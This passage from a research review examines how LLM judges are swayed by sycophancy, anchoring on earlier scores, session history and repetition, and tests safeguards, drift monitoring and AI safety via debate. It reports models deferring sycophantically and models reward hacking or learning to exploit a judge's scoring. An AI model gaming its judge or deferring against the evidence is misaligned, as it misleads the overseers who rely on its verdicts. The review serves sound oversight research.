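| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% |

The GPT, DeepSeek and larger Qwen models changed sides less often when they saw the decision they had already made. All four Claude configurations changed sides more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. The argument was the same whether or not the models saw their earlier decision, so the difference must come from the conversation around it.

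The number of arguments had only a small effect. The Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Many automated systems have a model revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and some keep the previous score in the prompt for the next round. Keeping the score creates a risk of anchoring, where an earlier number pulls a later judgment toward it. In the best-known human experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

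Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 answers of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. The answer's text never changed, but the judges saw it in three conditions:

- with no information about earlier rounds
- with a note that it was a revision
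- with the note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer. The judges did not know this. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
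| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores after seeing a low earlier score, though the effect on two of them was tiny. The increases in acceptance for the last two could be due to chance. Scores fell by an average of only 0.05 for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

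The pull did not always depend on the size of the earlier score. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's most likely first digit fell from 5 to 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The judges may have reacted partly to the number and partly to being told that the answer had failed before. The third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

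Using an earlier score can be rational when there is reason to think it is genuine. But a developer who asks for a second assessment usually wants an independent one. If the first was wrong, a judge that relies on it will tend to repeat the mistake.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found this with 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which sorted marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. People had supplied the correct labels. The original classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label.

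The researchers then attached wrong labels to the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

The main experiment used only low earlier scores, so it shows only that low scores can make a judge stricter. We don't yet know whether high earlier scores would make a judge more lenient. Leniency would be more worrying for safety review, because one careless approval could influence every later check.

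### Belief, leniency or deference?

Deference best explains the results from conversations. Most of the models that Kim and Khashabi tested gave way to a user's argument more often than they chose the same argument in a side-by-side comparison. If the argument had convinced them, it should have worked equally well in both settings. The Claude models in the legal experiment fit this pattern. The reversals that Dutta and Moharir recorded also look like deference, although a judge that drops a verdict after someone agrees with it is not deferring to that person's opinion. Such a judge may treat any challenge as a sign that it made a mistake.

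The fabricated evidence comes closest to changing the model's beliefs, because nobody in those prompts asked the model to agree and the change carried over into its advice. The change lasts only while the evidence stays in the context.

Relevant explanations probably made the answers they supported seem more likely to be right, rather than making the judges more lenient in general. Plausible explanations lowered the criterion, the measure of leniency, and helped wrong answers as much as right ones, but irrelevant explanations made the judges stricter.

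The influence of earlier scores is harder to interpret. A judge that copies a previous label may be deferring to whoever assigned it, or treating the label as evidence. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the judge that the label was random, since a judge that was only weighing evidence should then ignore it. The appeals added to wrong maths solutions are easier to interpret because flattery and pity are not evidence about mathematics. But without correct solutions for comparison, researchers could not tell deference from leniency.

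None of these experiments tested whether a judge that has given way once is more lenient on the next, unrelated case. The work on learning from examples suggests it might be, because a reversed verdict that stays in the context may act as an example for later verdicts.

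## What protects model judges?

A company can clear an LLM judge's context before each new case, which it can't do with a human reviewer's memory. The company can also edit what the judge reads, retrain the judge, and run the same test cases again with no memory carried over from the earlier run.

### A new session for every item

Companies often have a model judge many items in one session because it is cheaper. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how much this changes the verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each item came either in a new session or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

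The history changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons: about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because models sometimes answer differently when asked again. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already unsure.

Five earlier answers, the fewest Temkit tested, had about as much effect as fifty. This fits poorly with the curve Bigelow and colleagues measured, in which influence builds slowly at first. It also means starting a new session every twenty items would do little good.

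It is unclear which way the verdicts moved. Temkit describes a drift towards "no". But the paper's formula measures the change in the share of "no" answers after a mostly negative history, and the result of −0.11 means that share fell. A separate test of two models also found that "yes" became more likely after both positive and negative histories. If "no" answers did become less common, the earlier verdicts made these judges more lenient even when most of those verdicts were rejections. Had the verdicts acted as examples, one would expect a mostly negative history to make "no" more likely.

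A new session removes the influence whatever its direction, but it costs more because the company loses the saving from text that the model has already processed. If that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing items that should pass with items that should fail, but the trial of this idea gives it little support. Three models judged the items both in one session and in separate sessions, and their verdicts differed significantly between the two when the single session mixed good and bad items, but not when it ran from good to bad. Temkit prefers the mixed order because the share of "no" answers did not climb during the session, but that share should climb in the sorted order because the items get worse.

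### Earlier scores and the author's replies

Deleting an earlier score from the prompt prevents the anchoring described in the previous section, but it also removes any useful information the score provided. A developer who wants to use both scores can average them after the judge has given its own.

Withholding the author's replies has a clearer drawback. When Kim and Khashabi showed models two rival answers side by side, instead of presenting one as a user's reply, the models accepted fewer wrong challenges but also fewer right ones. In Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment, some models changed their decisions more often in a fresh prompt than in a conversation. Developers therefore need to test this safeguard on the judge they plan to use.

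### Merging copies without losing their sources

Schuster and colleagues found that when two social media users agreed, one copy of their table with both names above it moved the models' preferences far less than two separate copies did. Merging copies this way removes most of the effect of repeated text, and the judge can still see that two sources agree.

Deleting duplicates without recording their sources would discard evidence when those sources are independent. Suppose two laboratories independently measure the same melting point and publish identical tables. With the numbers from the earlier Bayes example, a program that keeps one table and discards all trace of the other leaves the judge 43% confident, when the evidence supports 69%. The lower figure would be correct if the second laboratory had copied the first. Since the text is the same in both cases, the judge needs information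 about the sources to tell them apart. Schuster and colleagues consider it inappropriate to remove duplicates from real search results without regard to source.

Listing outlets' names in a merged record is not always enough, because several outlets can publish the same report, as in the news articles that Metales and colleagues checked. Ideally, the record would also include where each outlet got its text. Reworded copies are harder to handle because software that looks for near-copies can miss them.

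### Instructions to ignore repetition and earlier scores

Schuster and colleagues also told models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility. The instruction ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction moved preferences back towards the government source. The correction was larger, as it should be, when one user's table appeared twice than when two users agreed. In most cases, though, it did not restore the models' original ranking of sources.

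Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions against anchoring in GPT-4.1. One was to disregard earlier scores, and the other was to assess each criterion step by step before scoring. The table shows how far its rating of one summary moved in response to low earlier scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. It also shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on the compliance messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly, first with no label in the prompt and then with a wrong one. The researchers measured the extra text on the summary.

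| Instruction | Change in summary's score | Accuracy, no label | Accuracy, wrong label | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | – |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 17.7% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 6.2% |

The warning did not protect the summary's score but seemed to protect the compliance verdicts, though not completely. With the warning, GPT-4.1 saw no label in one condition and corrected 29.7% of the messages that the original classifier had got wrong. It corrected 22.5% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning cost more and made the anchoring on the summary worse.

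*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split across a wider range of biases in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Instructions greatly reduced the models' preference for whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on tasks involving anchoring and related errors of judgment. An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but a developer can't assume that it will help, and it may do harm.

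### Fine-tuning a model to ignore repetition

Because instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They went through these steps:

1. They took 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about invented subjects and attributed them to newspapers and private individuals.
2. They wrote two prompts for each pair. One showed each table once, and the other repeated one of the two tables, chosen at random.
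3. They kept an unchanged copy of the model, called the teacher, and trained a second copy, called the student, by adjusting a small set of added weights.
4. They adjusted the student to minimise the loss below, which compares the probabilities that the two copies gave to the possible answers.

Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

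D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 60% when each table appears once, but 30% when the rival table appears twice. The first term keeps the student at 60% when each table appears once. The second term pulls the student from 30% up to 60% when the rival table appears twice, because both terms use only the teacher's answer to the version without repetition.

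The researchers then trained the student for 200 more steps on the first term alone, to preserve its original preferences between sources. They tested it on 361 other subjects and on two kinds of source absent from training. In the test prompts, they also told the model to consider the sources' credibility.

When a government source competed with a table that named no source, the method reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original size. When the government competed with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The method was supposed to leave these preferences unchanged, so it did not work perfectly in either comparison.

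The student learns to give the answer the teacher would have given without repetition, which may be wrong. If the teacher relies on an unreliable source, the student will too. The training also used single-letter answers and exact copies of tables, so it may not help a judge that reasons before answering or reads the same claim in four different wordings.

### Training a model to ignore opinions

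Consistency training applies the same idea to sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked a model a plain question and recorded its answer. They then added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its recorded answer anyway. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity, rather than its answer, to match across the two prompts.

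Both versions reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash by similar amounts, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions. The model generates its own training answers, so nobody has to write correct ones, but developers need to collect new answers from each model they train. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo generally gave worse results.

Irpan and colleagues warn that using the model's own answers also teaches it to repeat its mistakes more consistently, and that a model may learn to ignore too much.

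*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested the second concern with four kinds of consistency training on two small models. All four weakened the influence of a bare suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", but correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models became no better at telling good suggestions from bad.

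This may be acceptable for a judge, since an opinion without reasons is weak evidence and a second verdict should be independent. It would be harmful if the judge also learned to ignore sound arguments. The suggestions in this experiment contained no valid evidence, so it can't show whether that happened. But Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

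The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues put every suggestion before the question during training. When they moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harm. An author's objection to a verdict comes at the end of a conversation, so a judge with this training might still give way to it. Training with suggestions in several positions changed where the protection worked, so developers should include objections that arrive after a verdict in the training data.

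Consistency training can even make the problem worse, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task, but increased sycophancy, probably because the models were already consistently sycophantic and the training reinforced this. The increase was largest in models without instruction training and almost absent in instruction-trained models, the kind that companies use as judges.

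Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. Huang and colleagues compared a model's activity on prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and used the difference to shift the activity away from the biased pattern. This reduced biased answers by 26–32%. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted errors of judgment. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a judge from another provider usually don't have.

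### Fixed items that reveal a change in the judge

When an AI system's average score falls, either the system has got worse or the judge has become stricter. A developer can tell which by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old outputs, a method that also works with human reviewers. For a model judge, the set consists of outputs that people have already scored, called anchor items (the term is unrelated to anchoring). If the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

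Suppose a judge gives a system's outputs an average score of 80 out of 100 in March and gives the anchor items an average of 72. The table shows four possible results in April, assuming that any change in the judge affects new outputs and anchor items equally.

| System's score in April | Anchor score in April | Change in judge | Change in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 72 | none | 6 points worse |
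| 74 | 66 | 6 points stricter | none |
| 74 | 69 | 3 points stricter | 3 points worse |
| 80 | 78 | 6 points more lenient | 6 points worse |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. The system has become worse, but the judge has become more lenient, so the score has not changed and nobody looking at it alone would suspect a problem.

Scores also vary by chance, so a company needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Teams often rerun an ordinary significance test after every new item, but each test can produce a false alarm, so the risk grows with repeated testing. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that, on one dataset, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

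Li's alternative treats each re-scored anchor item as a small bet that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that a stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Li ran ten series of bets at once, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, and raised an alarm if any stake grew a hundredfold. The chance of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasted, and the observed rate was 3%.

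Li tested this method with Gemini models judging assistants' answers and summaries. When Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Those runs used 200 anchor items, and the judge re-scored one for every five new outputs. With 50 anchor items and one re-scored for every 20 new outputs, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each kind of text.

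A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the system appear to get worse. At its most cautious setting, Li's method attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistants' answers and in all 120 runs on summaries. The system had also got worse in half of those runs, but the method does not report this once it has attributed a decline to the judge.

The arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output, because a cheaper model did most of the routine scoring. People also have to label the anchor items.

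The placement of the anchor items also matters. If the judge always scores them in a new session, they can reveal an updated model or a changed prompt, but not the effect of a long queue. To detect that effect, the company would have to place them among the ordinary items, both early and late in the session.

### Changes between model versions

A provider's update can change a judge's standards even if the company using the judge changes nothing. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each, with marks out of 1,000. The August 2026 audit included five version changes, and all five shifted the average mark by more than chance would explain.

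| Change of version | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

These shifts went in both directions, so newer models are not reliably stricter. Judges are usually chosen by how well their marks correlate with human marks, which would also miss differences in strictness. All 12 models' marks had correlations with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most lenient model's average was 219 points above the strictest one's. Correlation depends on how a judge ranks essays, and a judge can rank them well while marking all of them too generously.

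Anchor essays can catch such shifts with little extra marking. Re-marking 20 of them under both versions would reveal four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

Correcting a judge's marks afterwards is harder. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each judge's average error, then subtracted it from the judge's other marks. This removed the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions, but the typical error across all the judges fell only from 191 points to 160. The judges also disagreed with people about particular essays, and subtracting an average error can't fix that. Some of the remaining error may come from the human marks, which were taken from exam practice websites.

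Asking the same model judge several times made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Companies should record which version of the judge gave each verdict and when, as *EPC* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, they won't know which verdicts an update affected.

### Panels of judges

If three judges each make a mistake in 20% of cases, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong in only 10.4%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong in 20%, and the company has paid for two extra judges without reducing errors.

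A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a ρ of 0.21 in a panel of ten LLM judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. Treating the judges as independent made one AI system look significantly better than another, without enough evidence, in up to 28% of comparisons.

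Studies have found little benefit in using a panel of judges over its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of several judges was not clearly better than the best judge's score on any of seven sets of scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge beat the panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker ones that shared the same errors. It also describes earlier work in which panels of small, varied models did better than one large judge. These results are compatible, since a company that doesn't know which judge is best may still gain from a panel.

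Taking more votes from the same model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a very weak judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

A panel of model judges is a poor defence against repetition. Repeated text reversed the preference of all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, so a vote among them would have reversed too. Merging the copies before any judge reads them would help more than adding judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that a panel shares and to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

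Letting a panel's judges criticise one another may not help either. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. The teams often acted less safely than single agents, largely because each agent checked less and left problems for others. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably fix this, but naming one agent as safety lead did. These agents were doing the work rather than scoring it, but a panel could fail the same way if each judge assumes another has checked the facts. A company could reduce that risk by collecting every verdict before the judges see one another's, and by making one judge responsible for checking the facts. Debate differs from mutual critique because it gives each side a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

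## Does hearing both sides in a debate protect the judge?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them debate questions too hard for a person to judge alone. If the systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them argues for a falsehood in every round. A full-time debate judge would therefore read false claims all day, each with the best case a capable model can make for it.

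### How a debate works

Both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, the systems can answer questions without debating.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and two well-trained systems should often give the same answer. Judges would then read most of the falsehoods early in training. If the claim is wrong, they would keep reading falsehoods throughout training.

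In the ideal version, the judge hardly has to consider the disputed claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, so Bob picks a wrong one and she splits that half again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

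Alice states her false total once, and every later step concerns a new and smaller claim. In the experiments with language models, by contrast, two systems usually argue for fixed answers over several rounds, so the judge sees the false answer repeatedly.

### Rebuttals and repetition

In a three-round debate, a judge might read the false answer once in the question, three times from its defender and three times in the opponent's rebuttals. Opponents sometimes adopt each other's claims. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gives an Arabic example in which a speaker against the motion made nearly the same assertion as an earlier speaker for it, in different words.

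Learning that a claim is false can reverse the effect of repetition in people, so a rebuttal in a debate might work as a correction. But the debaters rebut both answers, and the judge has to work out which rebuttal is right.

Repetition might also affect the judge without changing the verdict. If both answers come up equally often, familiarity should make both seem truer by about the same amount, so the judge would still choose the same one. The harm would appear later, if the judge had forgotten the rebuttal and saw the false claim again with no opponent to challenge it. An experiment that records only which side won would miss this harm.

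### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. They make the adviser defend the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), everyday use of a chatbot has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

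In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

Judges in that experiment had no reason to favour either answer beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges gave a verdict on a factual claim, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict.

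*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment, and the researchers also gave some of the same questions to model judges.

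The table shows how often judges chose the right answer, without help and then with it.

| Judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
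| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | – | 84.8% → 90.4% |

People did better after a debate in all three experiments. The last human result is the weakest, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart.

Much of debate's advantage comes from limiting the damage a wrong adviser can do. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with a lone adviser gave up a correct first answer in 51% of the 140 sessions where the adviser argued against it, and gave up a wrong one in 75% of the 83 sessions where the adviser was right. These rates give a d′ of about 0.65, not far from the 0.54 for the models that Kim and Khashabi challenged in conversation, although the tasks differed. Judges who accepted the scientific consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a lone adviser, compared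 with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the two formats.

However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so it may be too easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also looked at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That choice was right 71–88% of the time. Model judges were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. In debates, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but a little worse at accepting a right one.

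In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models arguing for only one side were as persuasive for false positions as for true ones when people had little confidence in their own answer. False positions were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. An opposing debater is therefore most needed on the obscure questions that overseers are least equipped to answer.

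### When debate helps a model judge

Debate helps model judges most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it beat letting the judge answer alone mainly on the tasks where the debaters could read an article the judge couldn't see. On questions of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone.

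The newer results follow the same pattern. The model judges in the table could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could lower it. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Of the five larger models that Carro and colleagues tested this way, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

They also used prompts to give models a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions rather than how firmly it held the belief.

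All of these debaters were prompted rather than trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that the main benefit of debate emerges during training. Debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in the judge's scoring than ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback did. It does not remove the risk, though, and Carro and colleagues cite another recent experiment in which training improved mathematical accuracy but debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

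### Tactics that work on people

A debater with weak evidence may try to persuade the judge through presentation instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: anchoring the reader on early information, logical fallacies, jargon, or length. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

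Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own. The researchers also kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

People who correctly named the side using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a tactic might protect a judge. But people answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so rejecting a side may instead have made them more likely to call it biased.

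### Do any of these experiments measure repetition?

Experiments that vary the number of debate rounds come closest to testing the effect of repetition. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between one round and three. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high, while GPT-3.5's dropped significantly after two. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as rounds continue. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate individual arguments, those for the wrong answer became less convincing from round to round. Extra rounds also add new arguments and lengthen the text, so neither study isolates the effect of repetition.

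There is some indirect evidence that repetition does not win debates. In the same experiments, weaker debaters tended to repeat quotations more than stronger ones did. When human judges chose wrongly, a common reason was that the debater with the right answer had reused old quotations instead of finding better ones. But when debaters have a word limit, each repeated quotation takes the place of new evidence, and that loss could hide any gain from familiarity.

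Only *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explicitly suggests that repetition harms judgment in debates. It looks at model judges that debate one another before scoring an answer, and proposes that an argument made early and "reinforced repeatedly" can anchor the whole discussion. This explanation for why debate made the judges less robust is supported by selected cases but was not tested.

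Almost nobody has followed the same judge over time. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that one could not influence the next, and the detective experiment did the same. This makes comparisons cleaner, but it excludes the influence of earlier debates on later judgments, which is the effect that matters for people who judge debates every day.

Khan and colleagues have the longest record, with 21 judges making 3,315 judgments over about nine weeks, or roughly 158 each. After training, nobody told the judges whether they were right. When they only read the debate transcript, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across successive experiments. A steep decline in their ability would probably have been visible, but a slow one could have gone unnoticed because the questions, prompts and models kept changing. The judges also never saw the same story twice, so they didn't encounter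 the same false claim in more than one debate.

The COVID-19 experiment is better suited to studying repeated exposure, because its judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each on a single subject. The main results pool all these sessions, but the researchers have released their data, so someone could compare each judge's early and late sessions without running a new experiment.

### The missing test

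None of these experiments varied how often a debater stated a claim while keeping the argument the same, and none asked judges days later what they believed. Researchers could do both by writing two versions of each debate and asking judges about their beliefs days later. The debater with the wrong answer would state the false claim once in one version and four times, in different words, in the other. Harmless filler would keep the versions equal in length. Some rebuttals would repeat the claim to deny it, and others would give only the correct fact.

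A week later, the judges would rate the truth of each claim separately, with new claims mixed in. If they rated the repeated falsehoods as truer than the ones stated once, repetition would have changed their beliefs, even if every debate had ended with the right verdict. Comparing the two kinds of rebuttal would show whether denying a claim makes judges more likely to believe it.

Testing whether judges become more lenient would require a longer study, in which the same people judge debates for months and occasionally assess new claims of known difficulty. Detecting a small change could take several thousand judgments, and the main test by Khan and colleagues produced only 953 in four weeks. Model judges would be easier to test, since identical copies can read each version of a debate.

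### Rules that limit exposure

A debate's designer can reduce how many false claims the judge reads. Researchers have tested some ways to do this, but they have measured only the effect on accuracy.

Shortening debates seems to reduce model judges' accuracy little, if at all. If the debaters speak at the same time, a single round also removes direct rebuttals, because neither side has seen the other's argument. Accuracy did not suffer, which suggests that immediate rebuttal, the main hope for protection against repetition, did little for those judges. Human judges may need more rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on questions about long texts. Limiting the length of each speech seems less likely to reduce accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested speeches of about 100 words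 and of more than 300 with human judges, and accuracy in debates stayed within the 86–92% range.

Verified quotations are the best-supported way to protect the judge. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could use only quotations, and less accurate when debaters could use only their own arguments. A quotation can be misleading, but it is a real part of the source, so a judge who reads only quotations sees the false answer far less often. Marking quotations as verified helps only if the judge takes the marks into account. Model judges trusted invented quotations as much as real ones until the researchers wrote stricter instructions. The method also requires a trusted text to quote from, which many questions lack.

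Cross-examination could end a false line of argument sooner. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which one debater questions a copy of the other from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what its later self has said, so a debater that has shifted position risks contradicting itself. None of the experiments here tested this. Some let the judge ask questions, but that didn't change people's accuracy in the science-fiction experiment.

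A more cooperative format might also reduce restatement, since advisers trying to agree have less reason to keep defending a point. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had advisers settle their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by about 3%.

The evidence on speaking order conflicts. In the detective debates, people chose the right suspect 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories always used the same order, so the difference may come from two stories being easier than the other two. Khan and colleagues found that people had little preference for either position, but models had a good deal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*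 (Carro and colleagues, 2025) found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In that study, both sides spoke at once and each debate was shown in both orders. This takes little extra work and cancels any advantage of position, but it does not change how often claims are repeated.

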